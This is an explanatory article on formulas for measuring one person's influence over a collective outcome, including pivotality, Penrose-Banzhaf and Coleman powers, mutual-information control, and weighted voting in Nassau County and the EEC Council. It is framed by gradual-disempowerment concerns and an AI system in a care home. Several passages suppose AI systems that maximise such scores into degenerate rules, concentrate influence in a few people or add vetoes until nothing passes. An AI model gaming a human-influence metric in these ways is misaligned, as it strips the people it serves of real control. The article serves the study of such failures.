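# Measuring a person's influence over collective outcomes: pivotality, Shapley shares, causal responsibility and control

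## What a measure of influence is asked to do

A measure of influence is a formula that assigns a number to one person's part in a collective outcome. The outcome may be a committee's yes-or-no decision, the division of a budget, or the state of a building after the people and the AI system that use it have acted. Political scientists use these formulas to compare voters, economists use them to divide joint gains, and computer scientists use them to apportion responsibility or to describe how much control an agent has over its surroundings. The formulas can give opposite answers for the same arrangement.

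That becomes a practical problem when somebody tells an AI system to keep people in charge. Suppose an AI system runs the doors, heating, meal plan and visiting hours of a care home with thirty residents. If the operator wants the residents to stay in charge, the software has to measure how much control each of them has now and how much each would have after a change to the visiting hours. It has to measure this for each resident separately, because the system can give one resident more control by taking it from another. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take the instruction literally and combine a power score for each human the AI system deals with into the quantity the system should increase.

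### Why anyone needs the number now

Much of the recent interest comes from a worry about gradual disempowerment, a term Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They mean that people lose influence over the systems that run their society bit by bit, as AI takes a larger part in them, without any machine seizing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes one way this could happen. People and institutions hand important decisions to automated systems that look more capable or efficient. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision or revise the arrangement. People might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought the idea to a general audience.

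*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the forecast, pointing out that such gradual scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. But a sceptic who wants to show that people are keeping their influence still needs a way to measure it, as does anyone who accepts the forecast.

Neither side yet has a measure that everybody accepts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of control may be too subtle for anyone to notice before humans have ceded their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It also lists three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing helpful augmentation of people from displacement of their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which influence is critically compromised, and measuring how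 well countermeasures work. None of this can probably progress far without a scale for measuring influence.

A measure of influence has to do more than count how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, observes that programmers who have AI write all their code need not be disempowered in any important sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* treats delegation as ordinary so long as people can still change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. *Who's in Charge* (2026) examines disempowerment more directly, in the first large-scale study of its patterns in real conversations with AI assistants. It found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to carry out word for word. The potential for disempowerment also rose over time in user feedback data, for reasons the researchers could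 not determine. However, the study concerns single users and does not address how to score several people who share one outcome.

The call for a formal score is older than this evidence. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that an AI system can do exactly what people intend and still leave them with less agency, because it can change what they intend. A system that recommends actions may narrow the options a person considers to just one, while the person still feels in control. In their simulations, an AI system could shift people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They therefore want agency to be an objective separate from reward, with evaluations of what people will still be able to do in the future. They think AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations.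 If so, the measure has to be explicit enough for a machine to compute, and the same machine may also act on the result.

### An indicator and a target

A number can serve as an indicator, which people read to learn how things stand, or as an optimization target, which a system tries to increase. The same formula may work well as an indicator but badly as a target.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind is the mildest. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets some who are not very good, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. In the extremal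 kind, optimization pushes the measure to extremes where the correlation no longer exists. According to the essay, this is harder to anticipate, since the system can behave well for a long time and then change sharply with little warning.

Some of this has a mathematical form. Write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the thing people want and ξ is the measurement error, and suppose an optimizer keeps only the top fraction α of options by M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes what happens as α shrinks towards zero:

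- If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, a very high score is still good news and optimization stays useful.
- As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of G, the correlation between M and G among the top options falls to zero, and further optimization gains nothing.
- Worse still, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing M higher lowers the expected G.

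Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They found that dependence does not change the kind of effect when extremes of both are rare. But they also constructed a case of harmful over-optimization in which extreme errors are common and extreme values of the goal are rare. So a measure that correlates well with the goal across everyday arrangements may not track it at the measure's highest values, which an optimizer seeks.

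An AI could raise a measure of human influence without benefiting people much. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that hands somebody a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. Every press changes something, but the holder has gained very little. Zhao, in an online comment, disputes that human empowerment is safe to maximize and points to the problem of choosing how far ahead the AI should look. With a short horizon it is myopic, and with a long one it never lets people spend their money, because unspent money keeps options open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and concedes that a single average doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. An AI system told to raise that number might do it by giving a great deal of influence to a few people.

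### Votes, rules and bits

The simplest collective outcome is a yes or a no. A *vote profile* is a list of how everybody voted. For example, YNY means that A voted yes, B no and C yes. A *decision rule* is a function that turns everyone's choices into one outcome, such as "the flat gets a dog if at least one of the two flatmates says yes". *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) counts any function from votes to a winner as a voting rule, even one that always follows the same voter or ignores the votes.

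A voter is *pivotal* when changing their vote alone would change the outcome. If two flatmates vote on a proposal and one yes is enough to pass it, each is pivotal when both say no, and neither is when both say yes. *Pivotality* is the probability that a voter is pivotal, given some assumption about how the others vote.

Under a *monotone rule*, an extra yes vote never turns a yes outcome into a no. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) calls this a sensible property for an election to have. The flatmates' rule is monotone. A panel of three might instead approve proposals by majority but reject any that receive unanimous approval, on the grounds that unanimity is suspicious. That rule is not monotone, because a third yes vote changes the outcome from yes to no.

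Two further quantities come from information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a yes-or-no variable that comes out yes with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one in four has 0.81 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose A votes by tossing a fair coin, and a clerk records the vote correctly three times out of four. The record says yes half the time, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knows A's actual vote still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the record, so the mutual information between vote and record is 0.19 bits. It would be zero if the clerk wrote at random, but 1 bit if the clerk always wrote the opposite of the vote, because mutual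 information measures how closely two variables are linked, regardless of the direction of the link.

### Five test rules

Five rules for three voters are enough to compare the measures. The table gives each rule's outcome for all eight possible profiles, with the votes in the order A, B, C.

| Rule | YYY | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
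| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Unanimity | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Odd-even | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed outcome | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the odd-even rule, under which the outcome is yes exactly when the number of yes votes is odd, fails to be monotone. It is troublesome because changing any one vote always flips the outcome, yet nobody can steer the outcome toward the result they want. A *degenerate structure* is an arrangement that scores high on a measure of influence although the people in it cannot steer the outcome.

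An optimizer can easily end up at the fixed outcome, even though it may look trivial. Suppose a voting machine misrecords each vote with a probability of one in ten, and an official wants a rule whose result survives such errors, which sounds like a reasonable aim. The result survives 90 per cent of the time when A decides, about 86 per cent of the time under majority rule with fair-coin votes, and always under the fixed outcome. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* notes that constant rules are exactly the ones that maximize this kind of stability, so an official who pursued only stability would choose a rule that ignores the votes.

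The baseline assumption is that all three vote independently and that each votes yes with probability one half, so every column of the table has a probability of one in eight. In social choice theory, this is called the impartial culture assumption (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*). It describes real voters poorly, because they talk to each other and belong to parties, but it is useful for scoring the voting rule separately from the electorate. The scores can be very misleading for a particular electorate. Under majority rule, A's vote never matters if B and C always vote alike, and it always decides the outcome if they always vote against each other. An AI system in a care home would need assumptions closer to how its residents behave. Heitzig and Potham give their AI system a model of how people behave for each goal they might have. When they score one person, they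 average everyone else's behavior over all the goals those others could hold.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Somebody who wants to know how much they matter might ask, "Would the outcome have differed had I chosen otherwise?" They might also ask, "Can I make the outcome I want more likely before I know what the others do?" *Steering* means making the outcome one wants more likely, given what one knows when choosing. The holder of the unexplained remote control can't steer, even though another button would have done something else.

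People confuse pivotality with correlation because the two are equal under ordinary rules. O'Donnell and Tan prove that for a monotone rule with independent fair-coin votes, a voter's pivotality equals the correlation between that vote and the outcome. The other votes either guarantee a yes, guarantee a no, or make voter A pivotal. When A is pivotal under a monotone rule, a yes vote always produces a yes outcome and a no vote produces a no. Switching A's vote from no to yes therefore raises the chance of a yes outcome by the probability that A is pivotal. With the two flatmates, A's yes makes the dog certain and A's no leaves it to B's coin, so A's yes raises the chance of getting the dog by one half. A is pivotal when B says no, which also has a probability of one half.

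Without monotonicity, A's pivotality can differ from the amount by which A's yes vote raises the chance of approval. On the panel that throws out unanimous approval, A is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, so A's pivotality is 3/4. A's yes carries the proposal half of the time, when exactly one of B and C votes yes, but defeats it a quarter of the time, when both do. A's yes therefore raises the chance of approval by only 1/4, from 1/4 to 1/2. Among monotone rules, pivotality is a perfect indicator of steering in this setting, but an AI system told to maximize pivotality and free to redesign the rule has no reason to keep it monotone.

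Four families of measures quantify a person's influence over a collective outcome. Pivotality measures count how often one person's choice would change the outcome. Shapley shares divide a joint result among the members of a group, giving each person the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Measures of causal responsibility apply to a single case after the event. They assign a person more responsibility when fewer other choices would have had to change to make that person pivotal. Measures of control concern what people can bring about. Some identify which coalitions can force a result, some measure how many bits of information a person's actions share with the later state of the world, and others measure the range of goals a person can reach.

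## Weighted votes in a county board and a European council

In a weighted vote, some members cast more votes than others, usually because they represent more people. A member with a fifth of the votes does not necessarily have about a fifth of the influence. A county board in New York and the council of the early European Economic Community both had members whose votes, at least on paper, could never change the result.

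The first pivotality measures came out of disputes about such bodies. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace how three people reached much the same idea, apparently independently. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published it in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, rediscovered it in 1965, when US courts had begun to demand that every citizen's vote count equally. The sociologist James Coleman proposed his version in 1971.

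### Six supervisors and 115 votes

Nassau County, on Long Island, used to have a board of six supervisors as its legislature. Under the voting plan in force from 1939, as Pittoni (1972) described it in the court ruling *Franklin v. Krause*, each supervisor had one vote for every 10,000 inhabitants represented, but no town could cast more than half of the votes. By the early 1960s, the two supervisors from Hempstead had 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. In the usual textbook version, a proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes. Lumen Learning's teaching page *Weighted Voting* uses these weights as an exercise and notes that Banzhaf used his index to argue that the system was unfair.

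Any two of the three largest members could reach 58, since 31 + 31 = 62 and 31 + 28 = 59. If only one of the three voted yes, the yes votes could total at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56. A proposal therefore passed exactly when at least two of the three largest members voted for it. North Hempstead had 18 per cent of the votes, but its vote could never change the outcome.

Court records suggest that the real quota was higher than in the textbook version, where the 62 votes of Hempstead's two supervisors come to 54 per cent and always win. Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, ruled for New York's highest court that the plan was unconstitutional. Hempstead had 57.12 per cent of the county's people, but its two supervisors cast only 49.6 per cent of the vote and could not form a majority. Geiler (1968), in the trial ruling in the same case, wrote that the county clerk cut the two supervisors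 to 31 votes each in January 1962, and Hempstead lost the surplus. If the board went on counting the lost votes in its total, 62 was 49.6 per cent of 125 and a majority required 63.

Every member would have had some power under a quota of 63. Long Beach and Glen Cove would each have been pivotal in 3 of the 32 ways the other five members could vote, and North Hempstead in 7. The textbook arithmetic is correct, but the board may never have used the quota it assumes.

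Banzhaf's idea had entered New York law before a court struck down the Nassau plan. As Spatt (1993) recounts in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, the state's highest court decided in 1967 that a weighted plan was invalid if some legislator could never cast a decisive vote. Each legislator's voting power also had to roughly match the population they represented, and the county had to prove this with a computer analysis. Nassau's supervisors adopted a computed plan in 1972, with weights of 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 and a majority of 71 out of 130. The plaintiffs called it a warmed-over version of the old one. Their description fits if the old quota was 63, because each supervisor is then pivotal in the same number of cases under both plans (15, 15, 11, 7, 3 and 3 out of 32).

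Pittoni struck down the new plan, but the higher court reinstated it in 1973. In 1989 the US Supreme Court called Banzhaf's method "unrealistic" in a New York City case, and in April 1993, according to Nassau County's *History*, Judge Spatt ruled the board itself unconstitutional. Pittoni had also quoted a more basic complaint from an older ruling, in which the court asked whether a legislator who casts 45 votes may make nine times as many speeches and telephone calls as one who casts 5. Banzhaf's count leaves out whatever a member achieves by persuading colleagues.

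### Counting the Council's pivotal cases

The Council of the European Economic Community had six members from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. In *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*, Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) analyse the rule that a proposal needed at least 12 of these 17 votes to pass.

The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* is pivotality with independent fair-coin votes. For one member of a body of n, it is

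β = η / 2ⁿ⁻¹,

where η is the number of ways the other members can vote that make this member pivotal, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways they can vote altogether. In the Council the other five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways.

- Germany is pivotal when the others' yes votes add up to at least 8 and at most 11. If France and Italy both vote yes, they supply 8, and six of the eight combinations of Dutch, Belgian and Luxembourg votes add no more than 3. If only one of France and Italy votes yes, Germany needs both the Netherlands and Belgium, while Luxembourg can vote either way. That gives two combinations with France and two with Italy, so the total is 6 + 4 = 10. France and Italy have the same count.
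- The Netherlands is pivotal when the others' yes votes come to 10 or 11. This takes exactly two of the three large states plus Belgium, and again Luxembourg can vote either way. There are three pairs of large states, so the total is 3 × 2 = 6. Belgium has the same count.
- Luxembourg is pivotal only when the others' yes votes come to exactly 11. All the other weights are even, so this never happens.

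The Netherlands had half of Germany's votes but three fifths of its pivotality, and Luxembourg was never pivotal. These figures apply to proposals from the European Commission. Other proposals also needed at least four states in favour, so Luxembourg could be pivotal as the fourth state alongside the three large ones.

If every member had voted by coin flip, Luxembourg would still have got the outcome it voted for half the time. Penrose showed that a member's chance of being on the winning side is 1/2 + β/2, where β is the chance that its vote is decisive. For Germany this is 66 per cent. The political theorist Brian Barry later named the two parts luck and decisiveness. A country that usually agrees with its neighbours can get the outcome it wants on almost every decision without influencing any of them. No member gets credit under this measure for a vote that passes 17 to 0, and the political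 theorist Arash Abizadeh objects to this.

One member can gain influence in this sense without another losing any. Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had settled their position by majority vote among themselves and then cast all 5 of their votes together. By Ruff and Pukelsheim's figures, Luxembourg's pivotality would have risen from 0 to 6/32 and each large state's from 10/32 to 12/32, while Belgium and the Netherlands would each have stayed at 6/32.

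Many researchers nevertheless rescale the scores to sum to 1, as those of the rival Shapley-Shubik index always do. Felsenthal and Machover show how this can mislead, using a committee of four in which three members must all agree and the fourth has a vote that never counts. Each of the three has a pivotality of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the rule changes so that any three of the four can pass a proposal, each one's pivotality rises to 3/8, but each one's share falls to 1/4. An AI system told to raise the share of one of those three would oppose the change, even though it gives all four members more influence.

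### Acting, preventing and initiating

Pivotality does not distinguish the ability to stop a decision from the ability to bring one about, but Coleman measured them separately. His *power of a collectivity to act* is the proportion of all vote profiles in which the proposal passes. In the Council, 14 of the 64 profiles reach the required 12 votes, so about 22 per cent of proposals would pass if each member voted by coin flip. A member's *power to prevent action* is the proportion of passing profiles in which that member could defeat the proposal by switching to no. The *power to initiate action* is the proportion of failing profiles in which the member could carry the proposal by switching to yes.

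Each of Germany's ten pivotal cases consists of one passing profile, in which Germany votes yes, and one failing profile, in which it votes no. Its power to prevent is therefore 10/14 and its power to initiate is 10/50.

| Council member | Votes | Pivotal cases of 32 | Pivotality | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 4 each | 10 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
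| Netherlands, Belgium | 2 each | 6 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging a member's power to block proposals and its power to get them through, weighted by how often proposals pass and fail, gives pivotality again. But we can't tell from the pivotality score alone which of the two powers is greater. The large states were much better at blocking proposals.

In the extreme case, where the Council required all six members to agree, every member's power to prevent would have been 1, including Luxembourg's. Only one of the 64 possible voting profiles would have passed a proposal, and each member's power to initiate would have been 1/63. If all thirty residents of a care home had a veto over any change to the visiting hours and voted by coin flip, they would pass about one proposal in a billion. Real residents agree more often than they would by chance, so this exaggerates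 the gridlock, but each added veto still makes the existing arrangement harder to change, which benefits whoever set it.

An AI system that maximized the power to prevent would therefore give members vetoes until almost nothing could pass. Maximizing the power to act would be no better, because that power is highest when every proposal passes regardless of the votes.

### One vote in a large electorate

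How quickly does pivotality shrink as a body grows? Take simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, n = 2k + 1. A voter is pivotal when the other 2k split evenly. Of the 2²ᵏ ways they can vote, (2k)!/(k! k!) have exactly k yes votes, so

β = (2k)! / (k! k! 2²ᵏ).

Stirling's approximation replaces k! with √(2πk) (k/e)ᵏ for large k. Most of the terms then cancel and leave 1/√(πk). Since k is about n/2, this gives

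β ≈ √(2 / (πn)).

With 101 voters, each voter's chance of being pivotal is 0.08, much higher than the 1/101 one might guess. The number of voters must grow a hundredfold to cut that chance to a tenth.

Penrose considered an assembly in which each country sends one delegate, who votes as the majority at home wishes. A citizen influences the result only if the citizen's vote is decisive at home and the delegate's vote is decisive in the assembly. In a country with a hundred times as many voters, a citizen's chance of being decisive at home is a tenth as large, so the delegate needs ten times the power for citizens of both countries to have equal influence. Penrose therefore proposed giving a nation of 400 million ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. By the same logic, weights in proportion to population give the citizens of large countries too much influence, a complaint Banzhaf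 made about the US Electoral College.

The argument also holds only if a delegate's power is roughly proportional to their votes. This is true to within 10 per cent for the states in the Electoral College under coin-flip voting, but it was clearly false in the six-member Council.

### Evidence from real elections

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip assumption against election results. In a large two-party election, the probability that one vote is decisive is about f(0.5)/n, where n is the number of voters and f(0.5) is the probability density of a party's vote share at one half. If voters flipped coins, the vote share would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so large elections would be extremely close. With a million voters, the standard deviation would be 0.05 percentage points, and a result of 51 to 49 would be twenty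 standard deviations from a tie.

The researchers used state results of US presidential elections (1960–2000) and results of elections to the US House of Representatives (1896–1992), the US Senate (1988–96) and both houses of state legislatures (1984–90), as well as European national elections (1950–98). For each set, they fitted a curve c·nᵅ to the distance between a party's vote share and one half. The exponent α would be −0.5 if votes were coin flips, and 0 if large elections were no closer than small ones.

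The best-fitting exponent for the presidential elections was −0.16, and in every other set the exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5. An exponent of −0.1 is a fair summary of the data, so pivotality falls roughly as 1/n⁰·⁹, which is much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n.

The same researchers identified the cause with a simulation. They took each year's results by congressional district, shifted them so that the national vote was a tie, and then shuffled the 435 districts at random among the states. This removed the swings that move a whole state, region or country at once, and the fitted exponent became −0.494. The square-root result holds for independent voters, but a recession or a scandal moves millions of real voters together. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, yet its vote share was not noticeably easier to predict.

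The error is proportionally larger in larger electorates. Suppose forecasters expect a party to win 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of 3 points. With 10,000 voters, the probability that one vote is decisive is about 0.1 per cent, while the coin-flip formula gives 0.8 per cent. With a million voters, the probabilities are about 0.001 and 0.08 per cent, so the formula's figure is roughly 75 times too high.

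Gelman and colleagues conclude that weighting votes in proportion to population is basically fair and that square-root weights give too little power to voters in large places. Applying their exponent exactly would give Penrose's nation of 400 million about 63 times as many votes as his nation of 4 million. They prefer the proportional rule, which would give it 100 times as many, because it is close enough and easier to explain.

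### Describing the rules or describing the voters

Defenders of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure reply that nobody should read it as a forecast. They distinguish *a priori* power, which depends only on the rules, from *a posteriori* power, which also depends on how people actually vote. Coleman similarly distinguished the formal power that a constitution grants from "behavioral" power. The economist Dennis Leech argues that every voter has a right to choose either way, so every combination of votes should get the same weight. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, adds that a priori scores are useful for comparing the roles in an institution and for finding who wins and loses from a change of rules, even if we can learn little from them about any particular decision.

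Gelman and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that Utah should not get extra electoral votes just because its voters lean so heavily towards one party that they are almost never decisive. But they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat voters equally and still let neighbours vote alike, and in such models a voter's chance of being decisive can shrink at any rate from 1/√n to 1/n. They think a general rule should at least match the patterns found in every electoral system they examined. Napel also concedes that the case for the square-root rule depends on whether one believes, or chooses to believe, that voters decide independently.

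The a priori defence is strongest for a score of zero. Luxembourg could never raise the total from 11 votes to the required 12, however the other countries voted, so data on their behaviour could not have changed its score. Positive scores are less secure because they depend on how the others vote. If France and Germany had always voted alike while the others tossed coins, the Netherlands would have been pivotal with probability 4/32 instead of 6/32, and Italy with probability 12/32 instead of 10/32. Somebody auditing a set of rules can therefore treat a zero as proof that a person's vote can never change the outcome, but needs evidence about the other voters before relying on a high score.

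The coin-flip assumption remains in use because there is no better neutral starting point. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) extends it to liquid democracy, in which people can either vote or pass their vote to somebody they know, who may pass it on again. The paper assumes that voters are equally likely to say yes or no, and that delegators are equally likely to choose any available delegate. A person's pivotality then includes the cases in which votes received from others tip the result. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, but simulating enough random elections gives a good estimate.

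### Scores for the five test rules

With three voters, A, B and C, there are only four ways B and C can vote, so the Penrose-Banzhaf scores are easy to check by hand. Under majority rule, A is pivotal in the two cases where B and C disagree. Under unanimity, A is pivotal only when B and C both vote yes. The table also lists Coleman's power to act.

| Rule | Pivotality of A | Pivotality of B | Pivotality of C | Power to act |
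|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Majority | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Odd-even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fixed outcome (yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ruff and Pukelsheim prove that, among monotone rules under which both outcomes are possible, majority rule gives the highest total pivotality and unanimity the lowest. For three voters, the totals are 3/2 and 3/4. The odd-even rule is not monotone, so it can exceed that range. Its total is 3, because each of the three voters has the same score as a voter who decides alone.

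## A committee decided by whether the yes votes are odd or even

Suppose three residents of the care home, A, B and C, form a committee on visiting hours. Each votes yes or no by secret ballot, and the committee extends the hours exactly when the number of yes votes is odd. For each combination of votes, the table also shows what happens if one member switches and which members get the outcome they voted for.

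| Votes of A, B, C | Yes votes | Outcome | Outcome if any one member switches | Members who got what they voted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 3 | yes | no | A, B and C |
| YYN | 2 | no | yes | C |
| YNY | 2 | no | yes | B |
| NYY | 2 | no | yes | A |
| YNN | 1 | yes | no | A |
| NYN | 1 | yes | no | B |
| NNY | 1 | yes | no | C |
| NNN | 0 | no | yes | A, B and C |

Switching one slip changes the number of yes votes by one, which makes an odd number even or an even number odd. Every member is therefore pivotal in all eight profiles and has a pivotality of 1.

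Suppose A wants longer visiting hours and must vote without seeing the other votes. The hours are extended in two of the four possible cases if A votes yes (YYY and YNN) and in two of four if A votes no (NYN and NNY). With fair-coin votes, the chance of an extension is one half either way, so A has no reason to prefer either vote. A's vote and the outcome are statistically independent, so the mutual information between them is 0 bits.

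Finding out how B will vote would not help A, because C's slip would still make the total odd or even with equal probability. The same holds for any number of voters. *Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2024) points out that knowing all the inputs but one gives no information about the result. If the clerk tossed a coin instead, each member would have the same chance of getting the outcome they want, but a pivotality of 0.

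### The rule that maximizes total pivotality

Computer scientists call a voter's pivotality under fair-coin votes the voter's *influence*, and the sum over all voters the *total influence* of the rule. Each influence is a probability, so with n voters the total can't exceed n. The odd-even rule reaches n, and the only other rule that does is its reverse, where the outcome is yes when the number of yes votes is even. There are only two because reaching n requires every switch of a vote to flip the outcome, so with three voters the outcome for NNN fixes the outcome for every other profile. Of the 256 possible rules for three voters, an AI system told to maximize total pivotality would pick one of these two.

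Adding up the correlations between votes and outcome leads to a very different rule. Write a yes as +1 and a no as −1, for votes and outcomes alike, and let xᵢ be voter i's vote and f(x) the outcome. With fair-coin votes, and a rule that produces both outcomes equally often, the correlation between vote and outcome is E[f(x)xᵢ], the average of their product. It is 1 if the two always match and 0 if they are independent. For other rules this average still serves as the score. O'Donnell and Tan find the best rule for an odd number of voters in one line:

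E[f(x)x₁] + … + E[f(x)xₙ] = E[f(x)(x₁ + … + xₙ)] ≤ E|x₁ + … + xₙ|.

Since f(x) is either +1 or −1, multiplying the sum of the votes by f(x) either keeps or reverses the sum's sign. The product is the number of members who got what they voted for minus the number who did not. Its average is highest when f(x) always has the same sign as the sum, which is majority rule. With three voters, the sum has size 3 in two profiles and size 1 in the other six, so the maximum average is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/8 = 3/2. Under the odd-even rule, the average is (2 × 3 − 6 × 1)/8 = 0.

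For monotone rules, a voter's pivotality equals this correlation, so the same limit applies to their total pivotality. This is why majority rule has the highest total among monotone rules, as Ruff and Pukelsheim found. The limit grows only as √(2n/π), where n is the number of voters. With 101 voters, no monotone rule can have a total pivotality much above 8, while the odd-even rule has 101.

The gap gives an auditor a simple warning sign that a rule isn't monotone. With thirty residents and fair-coin votes, the total for a monotone rule is at most about 4.3, so a higher total proves that some resident's yes can turn a yes outcome into a no. A rule that fails to be monotone in only a few profiles can still stay below that limit, so a low total doesn't prove that a rule is monotone.

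O'Donnell and Tan also give a formula that explains why the maximum lies where it does. Any rule can be written as a weighted sum of products of votes, in exactly one way. Majority rule for three voters is

f(x) = ½x_A + ½x_B + ½x_C − ½x_A x_B x_C.

The squares of the weights add up to 1. Total pivotality is the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the number of votes in its product. For majority rule this is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 3/2. The odd-even rule is the single product x_A x_B x_C with a weight of 1, so its total is 3. Total pivotality rises as weight moves from single votes to products of many votes, where the effect of A's yes depends entirely on how the others voted. A system that maximizes total pivotality has no single-vote terms, so a member cannot steer the outcome without knowing the other votes.

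### Deciding the outcome and getting one's way

Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, distinguishes a voter's decisiveness, which is pivotality, from the voter's *success*, the probability that the outcome matches the vote. Write S for success. The product f(x)xᵢ is +1 with probability S and −1 with probability 1 − S, so its average is 2S − 1. This is true of every rule. For a monotone rule with fair-coin votes the average also equals pivotality, which gives

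pivotality = 2S − 1.

This is Penrose's formula for the chance of being on the winning side, rearranged. It fails under the odd-even rule. Each member has a pivotality of 1, so under the formula each would always get the outcome they voted for. But each gets it in only four of the eight profiles, so S is 1/2 and 2S − 1 is 0.

An auditor could use 2S − 1 instead for all five test rules, but this depends on the voters being independent. Kirsch compares fair-coin voting with a model in which every possible number of yes votes, from none to all, is equally likely, as if the voters shared a mood that changed from one proposal to the next. With 101 voters and majority rule, a voter in this model is pivotal with probability 1/101 but succeeds slightly more than three quarters of the time, because the voters mostly agree.

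*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) defines a measure with the same strength and weakness. It is the probability of a yes outcome given that a person votes yes, minus the probability of a yes outcome given that the person votes no. Under the odd-even rule, if each person votes by flipping a fair coin, the result is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, as it should be.

They adopted it because of an example by Moshé Machover that is almost the reverse of the odd-even committee. Five people vote by simple majority, but they never split 3 to 2. The twelve remaining profiles, with zero, one, four or five yes votes, are equally likely. No single vote can change the outcome, so everyone's pivotality is 0. But the proposal passes with probability 5/6 if a given member votes yes and 1/6 if that member votes no, so everyone's prediction value is 2/3.

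Koster and colleagues find it counterintuitive that nobody in this group should have any power. They also allow a person without an effective vote to score above zero, such as a supreme leader whom the official voters follow. Such a leader arguably has a kind of power. But a spectator who copied the voters would produce the same statistics and get the same score, so separate evidence about who follows whom is needed to show that a person with a high prediction value influences the outcome.

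### Control and informativeness

Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting Power: An Information Theory Approach*, named these two ideas separately. A voter's *control* is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else's votes are known. A voter's *informativeness* is the average reduction in that uncertainty when only this voter's vote is known, which is the mutual information between vote and outcome. They argued that separating the two resolves several known paradoxes and lets researchers use data on how people actually vote.

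When votes are fair coin tosses and A is pivotal, the outcome is still a coin toss after B and C have voted, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If A is not pivotal, none remains. A's control in bits therefore equals A's pivotality.

A's informativeness is the average amount by which learning A's vote reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Under majority rule the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The outcome matches A's vote with probability 3/4, so learning that vote leaves H(3/4) = 0.811 bits, and A's informativeness is 0.189 bits. Under unanimity the outcome is yes with probability 1/8, so the initial uncertainty is H(1/8) = 0.544 bits. If A votes no, the outcome is certain and 0 bits remain, while if A votes yes, H(1/4) = 0.811 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.406 bits, so A's informativeness is 0.138 bits.

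| Rule and voter | Control (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Success | 2 × success − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides: A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A decides: B or C | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Majority: each voter | 0.5 | 0.189 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Unanimity: each voter | 0.25 | 0.138 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Odd-even: each voter | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
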